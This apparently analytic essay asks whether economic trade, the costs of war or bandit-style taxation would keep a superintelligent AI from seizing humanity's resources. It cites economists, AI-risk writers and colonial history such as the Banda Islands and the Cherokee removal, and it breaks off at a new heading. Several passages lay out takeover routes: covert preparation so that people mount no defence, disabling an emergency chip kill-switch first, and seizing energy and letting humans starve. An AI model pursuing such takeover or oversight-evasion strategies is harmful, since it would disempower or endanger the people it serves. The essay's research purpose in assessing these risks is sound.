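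Sherrinford reread the post about a year later for LessWrong's review of the best writing of 2024 and still endorsed it. The review comment states the conclusion more firmly, saying that the possibility of trade does not justify believing that an ASI would be harmless, because people and an ASI would probably not meet the conditions. The post gives good support for the claim that the possibility of trade does not justify this belief. Its case that the conditions would probably not be met rests mainly on the assumption that an ASI could take what it wanted, and it does not estimate what resources the ASI would use or lose in doing so.

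### The texts side by side

The quotation in each row is the wording that best shows which comparison the writer makes.

| Text | Trade compared with | Conclusion about | Words that place it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | Autarky | Peace | "to keep it friendly is to make sure it has read David Ricardo" |
| LessWrong commenter, about 2010 | Autarky | Peace | "A sufficiently clever AI should understand Comparative Advantage" |
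| Tabarrok | Autarky, with secure property | Jobs and wages | "human labor will not become worthless" |
| Econlib | Autarky, with secure property | Jobs and wages | "leaving humans to specialise where human time is the more efficient input" |
| Oks, quoted by Daigle | Autarky, with secure property | Jobs | "labor substitution is about comparative advantage, not absolute advantage" |
| *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* | Autarky, with secure property | Jobs and wages | "still become structurally worse for workers" |
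| *Will we ever run out of new jobs* | Autarky, with secure property | Jobs and wages | "less than required to sustain life" |
| *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* | Autarky, with secure property | Jobs | "simplifying assumptions that may not hold in an AI-saturated future" |
| Friedman | Autarky, with secure property | Wages and wealth | "people who have only labor to sell worse off" |
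| Reply in the LessWrong thread, about 2010 | Seizure | Safety | "the gain from trading with them to the gain from converting them" |
| *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* | Seizure | Safety | "it would much, much prefer to dispossess you of your resources" |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Seizure | Safety and wages | "eliminate humans in order to replace them with a better trading partner" |
| Yudkowsky | Seizure | Safety | "more profitable than taking away the other entity's land or sunlight" |
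| *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* | Seizure | What the law covers | "Europeans can become even wealthier by taking the land" |
| *Comparative advantage and AI* | Seizure | Safety and jobs | "it's often more optimal to just take things from the other side" |
| Thompson | Seizure | Safety | "whether to trade with or steal from" |

Some of these placements are debatable. Murphy discusses slavery, so he would count among the writers who consider seizure if labour were all an AI could take from people. But an AI could also take their land or energy, and he never compares trade with that, so he belongs with the first comparison.

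Comparing trade with seizure doesn't always lead to pessimism. Thompson's conclusion depends on what people can do in response to theft, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum reaches an optimistic conclusion. Its author imagines an AI that wants only paperclips, works for wages and spends them on paperclips. Murphy could argue the same up to this point, but the author also explains why such an AI would not steal. An attempt to take over might fail or be discovered too early. Theft would also weaken a legal system that AIs rely on themselves, and today's AIs might want its protection once newer ones had made them obsolete. Any of these reasons could turn out to be wrong, but they do address why an AI would prefer trade to seizure.

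Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that an AI much cleverer than people could leave them owning almost nothing without violating their property rights, by talking them into one bad bargain after another or selling them addictive substances. The freedom to refuse a bad price would not protect people who could no longer recognise one.

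## Whether the stronger party wants labour or resources

An AI that could take everything people own without risk or loss would still do better to trade if people's work were worth more to it than the land, energy and materials they use. That depends on what the AI is short of and whether it can get the same work elsewhere.

### The price of the Earth's sunlight

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky considers an ASI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight reaches the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about one part in 2.2 billion. He compares this to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and his point is that Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he has so much more.

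He then asks whether people could pay for the light. He compares this to planning to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. Arnault might even get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, but he will not pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. An ASI's alternative would be to make the goods itself, which is why the gains from trade in the energy example had an upper limit. If it got more out of sunlight than people did, it could make whatever they made with $77 of light for less than $77.

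Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people made better use of sunlight than an ASI could. This seems right, since crops store roughly 1 per cent of the light that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels already convert about 20 per cent. His remark about Native Americans is more cautious. He says only that their labour was not *necessarily* worth more to Europeans than their land, meaning that Ricardo's theory did not guarantee it.

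The $77 is the price of all the Earth's light, but people could survive on far less. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive. That is about five millionths of the roughly 174,000 terawatts the Earth receives, and in his analogy it would cost Arnault less than a twentieth of a cent. If an ASI could turn energy into food efficiently, human work would not have to be worth much to justify using the energy that keeps people alive. But this would be a reason to feed people, not to leave them the planet, because the rest of the Earth's light would still be worth taking.

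Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away. Yudkowsky replied in a follow-up that Arnault gives to causes he cares about, so the example depends on what Arnault wants, not on how rich he is.

### Small prizes and small costs

Matthew Barnett, in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, argues that having little to gain can also be a reason for peace. An agent that weighs gains against losses won't take something of little value if it would lose even slightly more by taking it. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, he writes, but an invasion wouldn't be rational, because the gains would presumably be even smaller than the losses. He thinks an ASI would gain very little from the atoms in human bodies, since the same materials are abundant elsewhere. To get them it would have to fight people who were trying hard to stay alive, and other AIs might come to see it as dangerous.

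Other readers answered with an argument from Yudkowsky's earlier writing, that an ASI would lose almost nothing by attacking humans. In his scenario, it uses advanced nanotechnology to build a weapon that kills everyone before anyone can respond. One reader added that the ASI may also gain more than it seems, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant star systems permanently out of reach. With more energy now, the ASI could send probes to some systems that it would otherwise lose.

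Barnett doubted such a weapon would appear suddenly. He expected nanotechnology to develop gradually and spread widely, which would give people time to build defences. Another reader replied that nobody has a theory of how fast AI capabilities will grow, so there is no good reason to assume gradual progress. That seems fair, but for the same reason nobody can assume a sudden jump.

Barnett is right that seizure isn't worthwhile just because it would take few resources, and the essay does not estimate how many it would take. But he compares those resources with the smallest possible gain, the atoms in people's bodies, and people occupy much more than that. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is nearly 9,000 times the roughly 20 terawatts that people use for all purposes. That would be a trivial amount to an ASI that owned the Sun, but it is still far more energy than a war on Earth is likely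 to use. The energy spent on fighting is therefore unlikely to deter such an ASI, though the risk of losing its own resources or the reactions of other powerful AIs might.

The comparison with Arnault also assumes that the ASI already has the rest of the Sun's light. For an AI that had not yet left the Earth, the planet's power stations and factories would be most of what there was to take. Such an AI would probably also depend more on people to keep those factories running.

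### Why people do not trade with ants

Grace thinks both sides of this argument are mistaken to treat people as owners of a fixed stock of things. When someone says that an AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants, she takes the unstated reasoning to be "Why negotiate when you can steal?" But ants could do many useful things that people cannot get by force. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, repair small cracks, or keep other insects off crops. People can take little from ants except their dirt and the scraps of food they were eating.

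Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, and guesses that $5 would be enough to draw them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, and she supposes a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs a day. One colony could therefore keep the floor clean for $5, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, but the trade would fail only if the ants' work were worth very little.

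According to Grace, people don't make this bargain because they can't explain it to the ants. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to people, so the analogy fails on the most important point. Grace writes that a limited vocabulary would be enough for some deals, since even "go over there and we won't kill you" would save both sides trouble.

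In that example, "Go over there and we won't kill you" is a threat. The ants would be better off moving than dying, but worse off than if people had left them alone. The ability to communicate makes trade possible, but it also lets a stronger party give orders and demand tribute. Grace establishes that a stronger party cannot collect work the way it collects objects, because the workers have to be alive and do what it asks, but she doesn't establish that it would have to pay them.

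Ants also own very little that people want. In a kitchen or a garden, their work could easily be worth more than the space they take up. On a building site, the space is worth more, and one of Yudkowsky's readers points out that people do not move ants out of the way before pouring cement. Builders who could talk to ants would probably ask them to leave, but would not give up the site.

Grace also concedes that ants can do things people can't, and that there may eventually be nothing people can do that AI can't. She expects AI might become very powerful before then, in which case people could remain useful for odd jobs for some time. She adds that even a creature with no skills can be worth making a deal with if it can agree to get out of the way. How much people would get for doing so depends on how hard it would be to remove them.

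### Chips or energy

People might still have useful work to do after AI surpasses them at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, explains when this could happen. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. It still makes sense to leave an hour-long appointment to the human, because using the AI for it would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

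The example works because computing power limits how much AI there can be, but people do not need it to live or work. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint. Both AIs and people do need energy, however. If more energy were all it took to get more computing power, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He thinks horses disappeared from cities for a similar reason. They took up urban land and human effort that had become more profitable to use in other ways.

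The same condition appears in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that AIs gain more from continued trade with people than from a single attack. This requires people to have something to sell. People could sell resources that AIs value more than they do, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such trade would last only until the resources had changed hands. After that, peace would depend on the value of human work.

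They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task this involves. It would not be short of time, since it could copy itself, but it might be short of chips. Any computing it used to steer a repair robot would then be unavailable for finding primes. It would do better to hire people to maintain its servers in exchange for something it could spare, such as a vaccine formula. This trade could continue however capable the AI became, as long as it remained short of a resource that people did not need.

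If the AI were short of energy instead, it would do the repairs itself, because it could do them with less energy than a person needs to live. Salib and Goldstein concede that their model then "breaks down" and that the AI would have a strong incentive to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark."

In practice an AI could be short of both labour and resources, and whether it gained more from trade or expropriation would then depend on the value of chips relative to energy. In an invented example, a repair takes a person an hour, and the person needs 10 units of energy to live for every hour worked. The AI could do the same repair with 1 unit of energy and one hour of a chip's time. The person owns the 10 units, and the AI would lose nothing by seizing them.

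| Value of a chip-hour to the AI, in units of energy | Most that an hour of the person's work can save the AI | What the AI gains by seizing the person's energy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |

When a chip-hour is worth 20 units, the AI gains more by hiring the person than by seizing the energy, if the wage is below 11 units. When a chip-hour is worth only 2 units, seizure is better even if the person works for nothing. The upper limit on the gains from trade in the earlier energy example does not apply here, because that example had only one resource, which both parties used for everything. But the top row is not a complete argument for paying people, because an AI that could force the person to work, and let them live on their own energy, would save the full 21 units.

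### Which limit applies

Salib and Goldstein call both chips and energy plausible limits and do not predict which will matter more. Smith expects chips to matter more. He cites Rock's law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have not risen in the same way, so he concludes that something other than energy makes computing power hard to produce. This is weak support, because Rock's law is about the cost of a factory, not of a calculation, and computing has become much cheaper while factories have become more expensive.

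Recent experience doesn't clearly favour chips either. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast that his company was no longer short of chips and had some it could not plug in, because it lacked enough finished buildings with a power supply. That is one company's account of one moment, and the shortage was partly of construction and grid connections, which data centres could lack even if the total supply of energy were ample.

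Smith's 2026 repost of the article adds a third, political kind of limit. Its introduction lists, alongside the shortage of computing power, restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use, and mentions a hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders has advocated. Smith favours some kind of legal limit, though perhaps not that one. Such a cap would make computing power scarce while leaving energy for people, as in the top row of the table, but only as long as governments could enforce it against the AIs and their owners.

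We could infer little about an ASI even from good evidence about the present. An AI that is short of chips has a reason to build more factories, and if it is good at building them, the shortage will ease. Chips would then lose value relative to energy, and the AI would move down the table. Salib and Goldstein are right that human comparative advantage does not run out merely because AI becomes more capable, but greater capability could remove the shortage that makes human work valuable.

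### A wage too low to live on

Even if courts protect everyone's property perfectly, a person in the bottom row of the table who owns no energy cannot live on their wage. The AI would pay up to 3 units for an hour's work, so the person has a comparative advantage, a job and a positive wage, but they need 10 units to live. In this example, the turning point is the same with or without property rights. When a chip-hour is worth less than 9 units, a person's work earns less than the energy it requires, and an AI that respected no property would rather have the energy than the worker.

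*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that comparative advantage does not by itself ensure that people flourish, because it determines who should do which task, not what they will earn. One of Yudkowsky's readers gives the example of farmers who can no longer pay their rent because mechanised cotton plantations have outbid them for the land. These farmers lose their living because somebody else can make more money from the fields, even though nobody takes anything from them.

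Smith gives two real cases in which distant buyers could pay more than local people. Agricultural businesses use most of the water in the Colorado River, and households in the area sometimes run short of water. In India, growing crops for distant markets is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in the late nineteenth century.

Smith also argues that AI can never become so abundant that comparative advantage stops mattering. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so using AI for its least valuable tasks always means giving up something better. If this is right, there will always be some work worth leaving to people. But the wages for that work might buy a lot of software and very little food, because growing food takes land and energy, and rising demand for AI could push up the price of both. Smith accepts that the owners of AI might bid up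 energy prices until people could not afford fuel or even food, although he expects most governments to step in before that happens.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Barnett gave two reasons why wages might stay high. First, AIs might be hard to multiply, for instance because the law required a permit for each new one, and labour would then remain scarce compared with machines and buildings. Second, some AIs might want things because people had made them, as shoppers do when they buy Amish crafts. In a very large economy, even a tiny share of spending on such things could support everyone. Another reader replied to the first point that labour cannot stay scarce if money can cheaply buy more AI workers. The second is harder to dismiss, because an AI could not satisfy a taste for human-made goods by making them itself. But nobody in the discussion gave evidence that AIs would have such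 a taste.

If property is secure and AIs bid up the price of land, landowners become richer and can keep enough land to live on. The danger then falls mainly on people who have only their labour to sell, as Friedman expects. Landowners would have the most to lose if property were not secure.

### The Banda Islands

A stronger party that needs work done may not need the people who are doing it. The Dutch conquest of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, is an example. In the early seventeenth century these small islands were practically the world's only source of nutmeg and mace. The Dutch East India Company, which had its own army and fleet, bought spices there for nearly twenty years before it took the islands.

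The Company wanted to be the only buyer. It obtained treaties that promised it all the nutmeg at fixed prices, but the islanders kept selling to Javanese, Malay and English traders. The islanders imported much of their food, and the Dutch offered them too little rice and cloth. In 1609 the islanders killed a Dutch admiral and some of his men, and years of intermittent fighting followed.

In 1621 the Dutch East India Company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded the Banda Islands with about 2,000 men. His soldiers burned villages, executed more than forty of the islands' leaders and shipped nearly 800 people to Batavia, now Jakarta, as slaves. Many others starved in the hills or fled by boat. The Company then divided the nutmeg groves into about seventy plots and granted them to Dutch settlers, who worked them with enslaved people from other parts of Asia. Some of the surviving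 Bandanese had to teach the newcomers how to tend the trees.

Historians usually put the population before the conquest at about 15,000, and the number of Bandanese left on the islands afterwards at about 1,000. Both figures are rough because nobody had taken a census. The difference between them includes people who were enslaved elsewhere and an unknown number who escaped, so it is not a death toll. Some refugees settled in the Kei Islands, where their descendants still speak a Bandanese language.

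Nutmeg needs people to pick and dry it, so labour on the islands was valuable throughout, but the Company did not need the islanders to provide it. The trees kept most of their value under new owners, the skills could be taught, and the Company could buy enslaved workers elsewhere. The Bandanese were like someone selling a cookie to a buyer who could get one from someone else. An AI could reason as the Company did, though it might replace people with machines instead of other people.

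The case only partly tests whether labour or land is worth more, because much of the Company's gain came from keeping nutmeg away from its competitors, which let it charge more in Europe. An AI might have no such motive. Replacing the islanders was also expensive, since the settlers had to keep buying slaves as earlier ones died. On Ambon, about 200 kilometres away, the Company instead left most of the clove growers on their land and made them sell to it alone, at a price it set.

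## What fighting costs and who benefits from avoiding it

The Dutch East India Company took the Banda Islands with about 2,000 soldiers. If the islanders had been able to sink its fleet or destroy every nutmeg tree, the Company might have gained more by continuing to buy from them. Some people expect peace between humans and AI for a similar reason. They think the resources used up or destroyed in a seizure, together with the risk of losing, would outweigh what even a very capable AI could gain.

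This argument does not depend on gains from trade. Two neighbours who made the same goods at the same opportunity costs would have no reason to trade, but both could still lose by fighting.

### Dividing resources between production and fighting

Economists who study appropriation usually assume that each side has limited resources and must divide them between producing things and fighting over them. A formula called a contest success function then turns the two sides' efforts into shares of the prize, or into chances of winning all of it. In a standard version, if the sides put *F*₁ and *F*₂ into fighting, the first side gets

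*F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ).

The exponent *m* measures how decisive extra effort is. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its opponent gets two thirds of the prize when *m* is 1 and eight ninths when *m* is 3.

Hirshleifer used this formula in *The Paradox of Power* (1991). In his model, everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and they divide it according to how hard they fight. Suppose *m* is 1, each side has 100 units of energy, and each unit used for production makes one unit of output. Each side then does best by putting half its energy into fighting, so together they produce 100 units instead of 200, and each gets 50.

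Now suppose that one side has 150 units of energy and the other has 50. Each again puts 50 units into fighting, which is all the poorer side has, and they split the 100 units that the richer side produces. The poorer side ends up with as much as it started with, while the richer side loses two thirds of its wealth. A unit spent on fighting reduces the amount left to split equally whichever side spends it, so both have the same incentive to fight until the poorer side runs out. Wealth starts to affect the split when the gap is larger. With 100 units against 10, the richer side would take about 70 per cent of what is produced.

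Fighting is not inevitable in these models, even between strangers who meet only once. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, finds that neither side will arm if arming has too little effect on who wins, and that one side can dominate the other without fighting. Other things being equal, the less productive side has more power because it gives up less output when it arms. An ASI would give up a lot of output for each unit of energy it put into weapons, but it might need very little energy to make them.

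A model in which both sides fight over a common pool poorly describes a conflict where a strong party can keep its own property safe while it attacks a neighbour. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, therefore treat attack and defence separately. Each side can use its resources for production, for weapons to take the other's property, or for fortifications to protect its own.

The table below uses a simplified version with invented numbers, in which only the strong party can attack. The weak party has 10 units of energy and first decides how much of it, *H*, to use for defence. The strong party then decides how much of its own energy, *G*, to use for attack. It takes the share *θG* / (*θG* + *H*) of the weak party's remaining energy, where *θ* is the effectiveness of a unit of attack relative to a unit of defence. Each party chooses the amount that leaves it with the most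 energy.

| Effectiveness of attack (*θ*) | Weak party spends on defence | Strong party spends on attack | Strong party's net gain | Weak party has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.45 | 4.05 | 0.5 |

When attack is no more effective than defence, the weak party can prevent any attack, though it may have to spend half its energy. When attack is a hundred times as effective, the strong party gains about 4 units by attacking, whereas trade could save it at most 1 unit in the earlier energy example. It also spends less on attacking than it does when *θ* is 4, so low military spending by a strong party would not mean its neighbours were safe.

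### Why a settlement should be possible

In the last row, the two parties use up 5.45 units of energy to decide who gets the rest. Both could have more if they agreed on a division beforehand and saved that energy. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that the same is true of wars between states. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is nearly always some division that both would prefer to a war.

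Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight, and fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose side A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *a* and *b*, measured as fractions of the prize. A expects *p* − *a* from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Both would prefer any division that gives A more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b*. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and it exists however lopsided the odds are.

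The costs in this formula are relative to the value of the prize. Fearon notes that *a* and *b* would be large even in a war that did little damage, if the two sides had little to gain from winning. Barnett makes the same kind of argument about Costa Rica in the previous section.

The result depends on three assumptions, which Fearon considers fairly weak. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side can like gambling so much that it prefers an even chance of the whole prize to a guaranteed half. And the sides must be able to divide what they are fighting over, or compensate each other with something else. For example, princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the disputed thing cannot be divided.

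Fearon explains why wars happen anyway mainly through private information and commitment problems. If both people in his example were sure they would win, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Talking might not correct the mistake, because each can get a better deal by exaggerating their strength. In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it, for example after becoming much stronger.

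### How little a settlement can leave

Salib and Goldstein apply this reasoning to humans and AIs. In their example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40 per cent from fighting and would prefer a settlement that gave it 40 per cent plus part of the 20 per cent saved. The first row of the table below uses their figures, and the other rows vary the odds and the share destroyed.

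| Strong side's chance of winning | Share of resources destroyed | Strong side expects from war | Weak side expects from war | Weak side's share in a settlement both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 0.8–20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99–1.99% |

In the last row, the strong side expects about 98 per cent of all resources from a war, so it won't accept a settlement that leaves the weak side more than about 2 per cent. The weak side would do even worse by fighting. Both sides gain from avoiding the war, although the weak side gives up nearly everything in the settlement.

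If the strong side wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a share *d*, the most it will leave the weak side in a settlement is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). With a 99 per cent chance of winning, this is roughly the share that the war would destroy. The ability to do damage can therefore protect a side that has almost no chance of winning. Fearon's result shows that avoiding war leaves more to divide, but it doesn't determine who gets the extra. In the third row, the weak side could get at most 20.8 per cent, but the strong side might offer only slightly more than 0.8 per cent and refuse to negotiate further.

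The strong party can credibly threaten war only if it expects to end up with more than it already owns. In the energy example, it has 100 of the 110 units. With a 99 per cent chance of winning and 1 per cent destroyed, it expects about 107.8 units from a war, so the weak party could keep at most about 2.2 of its 10. If the war would destroy more than about 8 per cent of everything, including the strong party's own energy, the strong party would do better to leave things as they were.

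An AI that owned very little would be harder to deter. If it had an even chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of all resources, and the winner took the rest, it would expect to end up with 40 per cent of the original total. That would be a large loss for a party that already owned 91 per cent, but a large gain for one that owned 1 per cent.

No row in the table depends on comparative advantage, since neither side has to make anything the other wants. If the two sides could trade, war would also destroy the gains from trade, but these may be small. In the energy example, trade at 0.5 R per M is worth a third of a unit to the strong party, so it would attack if it expected more than 100.33 units from a war, instead of more than 100.

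Whether people could live on 2 per cent depends on what the sides are dividing. Farming uses about a third of the Earth's land, so 2 per cent of the land would not feed everyone with present methods. But 2 per cent of the Sun's light is tens of millions of times what the Earth receives. In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objected that the word "disempowerment" covers both a world in which people live very well on less than 1 per cent of all income and much worse outcomes.

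If the most the strong side would leave the weak side were too little to survive on, there might be no settlement both would accept. People who would starve on 2 per cent have nothing to lose by fighting for a 1 per cent chance of winning, so they would prefer the gamble, contrary to one of Fearon's assumptions. The strong side would prefer war to leaving them enough to live on.

### Whether fighting would stay expensive for an AI

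Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful and almost certain of winning to ignore what it would lose by fighting. Its weapons would have to be cheap, kill people without damaging the world's resources, and work too quickly for anyone to respond. Otherwise, people facing defeat could destroy what the AI wanted, as retreating armies have burned their own crops.

Salib and Goldstein offer only sketches of how to prepare for this. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky. An automatic system could also cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing the chips could hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people, who do most of their ordinary computing on simpler hardware. In the table, raising the destruction from 1 to 20 per cent increases the most that a strong side would leave from about 2 to about 21 per cent.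 But the system would help only if the AI could not disable it first, and an accident could trigger it.

Attacking could still be the better choice for an AI that was not powerful enough to ignore the risks and destruction. Salib and Goldstein say elsewhere in the article that the choice depends on whether the AI expects to gain more from disempowering people than from continuing to cooperate with them.

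Barnett makes the broadest case for compromise in his comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024). Carlsmith observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on AIs being able to take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI's choice becomes much more complicated. Barnett argues that even an AI with entirely different values from ours would have a good lawful alternative to taking over. It could seek the right to own its labour and then earn its resources, like the AI described earlier that works for wages and buys paperclips.

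A violent takeover would have to be better than this alternative, and Barnett doubts that it would be, because the AI might be defeated, discovered early (especially if it needed allies) or resisted by other AIs with their own goals. He expects any future wars of conquest to be between coalitions that each include both humans and AIs.

He adds that if different values were enough to make powerful agents seize control, there should have been many more attempts to take over the world. He doesn't fully share the values of most other people, yet they haven't violently disempowered him. This is weak evidence about an ASI, because hardly anyone in history has had a realistic chance of conquering the world.

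His point about the lawful alternative is stronger. Suppose an AI expects to eventually own 95 per cent of all resources without breaking any laws. If it started a war that had a 95 per cent chance of success and destroyed 5 per cent of those resources, it would end up with about 90 per cent on average, so it would do better to keep the peace. But war is unattractive to this AI because it already expects to own nearly everything.

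Barnett accepts that AIs might lawfully acquire almost all wealth, and he doesn't consider this very bad in itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that this outcome could still end in catastrophe for humans. AIs that had gained power lawfully might decide that people used too many resources. They could then reduce people's rights and numbers by legal means until only a small population remained in something like a nature reserve.

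Another reader, Erich Grunewald, pointed out that the Neanderthals died out even though violence against them was also costly and risky for modern humans, who did not act as a single group either. Barnett replied that this shows only that a less capable population sometimes disappears, not that it does so by default. He is right that one case proves little, and researchers still disagree about how much violence contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction.

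A covert takeover would avoid many of the costs Barnett lists, because people don't resist one they haven't noticed. If the weak party spends nothing on defence because it doesn't expect an attack, *H* is 0 in the formula above, and even the smallest attack takes everything. The AI would still risk discovery while it prepared, but this risk would be lower if it could act without allies. A sudden attack with a new weapon, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, would reduce both the destruction and the chance of failure, but nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible.

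Secrecy also makes a settlement harder to reach. People will not make concessions to an AI they don't know to be dangerous, and an AI that demonstrated its strength would lose the advantage of surprise. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that failures of information are especially likely between humans and AIs, partly because it is hard to measure what AI systems can do or understand how they work. Suppose an AI correctly thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, while people put its chance at 50 per cent. The AI will demand at least 79.2 per cent of the resources and people at least 40 per cent, so no division will satisfy both.

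The amount a war would destroy could also change. The economist Garett Jones has suggested that the restraint powerful countries now show towards weak ones is evidence against doom from superintelligence. *AGI & War* replies that this restraint depends on the value of human work, which AI could reduce.

### Treaties and battles in North America

In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed many more treaties with Native Americans than it fought battles with them, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) attributes the change largely to a fall in the cost of fighting.

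European settlers brought royal charters to land that tribes already controlled, and each side had to decide whether to press its claim, as Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* explains. In Anderson and McChesney's model, that decision depends on the relative costs of raiding and trading. An article in The American Conservative gives examples of what could change those costs. Better weapons on one side make violence more likely, whereas negotiation is easier when a tribe has clear land rights that other tribes recognise.

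Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, which gave them a reason to look for peaceful solutions. A larger standing army let them leave more of the fighting to soldiers paid partly by taxpayers in the rest of the country. War was still expensive overall, but the people who wanted the land bore less of the burden. Fearon deliberately leaves aside wars in which those who decide to fight do not bear the burden. An AI that fought with stolen weapons and computers would also leave much of the expense to others.

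The timing fits Anderson and McChesney's explanation, but it also fits several others. The United States acquired Texas, Oregon and California in the 1840s, and the gold rush soon brought many more settlers west, so there was more land to fight over. More fighting could also have led the government to enlarge the army. Anderson later argued in a book that wars increased after the Civil War because a standing army needed someone to fight, according to a review published by the Independent Institute. That explanation is based on the army's interests rather than the settlers' costs, which are the focus of the 1994 model.

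We also learn little from a treaty about how much the weaker side kept. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied the terms of treaties with Native Americans and concluded that the government used its military superiority to reduce the prices it paid for land. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020), which describes Anderson and McChesney's analysis as the closest to its own, emphasises that relations were coercive even when the two sides avoided outright war.

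The decades with more treaties than battles include the 1830s, when the United States forced tribes in the Southeast to move west of the Mississippi. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without the authority of their national government, signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all the Cherokee land in the East for $5 million and territory in the West. Most Cherokee rejected the treaty and stayed until soldiers rounded them up in 1838. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 of the 16,000 Cherokee died as a result of the removal.

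## Output that exists only if its producers keep some of it

The land that the Cherokee had to leave kept its value after they had gone. A stronger party can also seize this year's crop, but farmers who expect to lose next year's as well will plant little more than they can eat or hide. If an ASI wanted things that people make, it might get more over the years by leaving them part of what they produced.

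Unlike the arguments about fighting, this one holds even if people cannot resist. But someone who leaves people part of their output can still take the rest without paying for it, and the argument covers only things that wouldn't exist unless people made them.

### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson developed the argument to explain why people put up with dictators. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) describes China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he stole from his subjects continuously and the bandits soon moved on.

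Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit will take it. A stationary bandit controls one territory, keeps other thieves out and robs the same people every year, so he loses revenue if they stop working. Suppose his subjects would produce 100 sacks of grain if he took nothing, and one sack fewer for each percentage point of tax. At a rate of 90 per cent, they produce 10 sacks and he gets 9. At 50 per cent, they produce 50 and he gets 25, which is the most he can collect.

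A ruler who taxes his subjects gains when they become more productive, and Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest. If he collects a third of any extra income, he will spend money on roads or flood defences as long as the last dollar spent adds at least three dollars to what his subjects produce. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a majority governing in its own interest takes less than an autocrat, because its members also earn income in the market and lose some of it when taxes reduce output. An autocrat whose only income is taxes has no such reason to set a rate below the one that raises the most revenue.

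The argument depends on how long the ruler expects to last. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by confiscating anything worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson adds that an autocrat's promise not to confiscate is never fully credible, since no court can hold him to it. His subjects will invest less than they would if they trusted him, even if he means to keep his word.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Olson treats rulers as profit maximisers, and he names Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who were not. Both held power for decades, and famines under their rule killed millions of the people whose grain they collected. The objection may matter less for an ASI, which could be better than a dictator at working out what serves its goals, but Olson's argument would still apply only if the ASI wanted what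 people produce.

### A patient ASI that taxes

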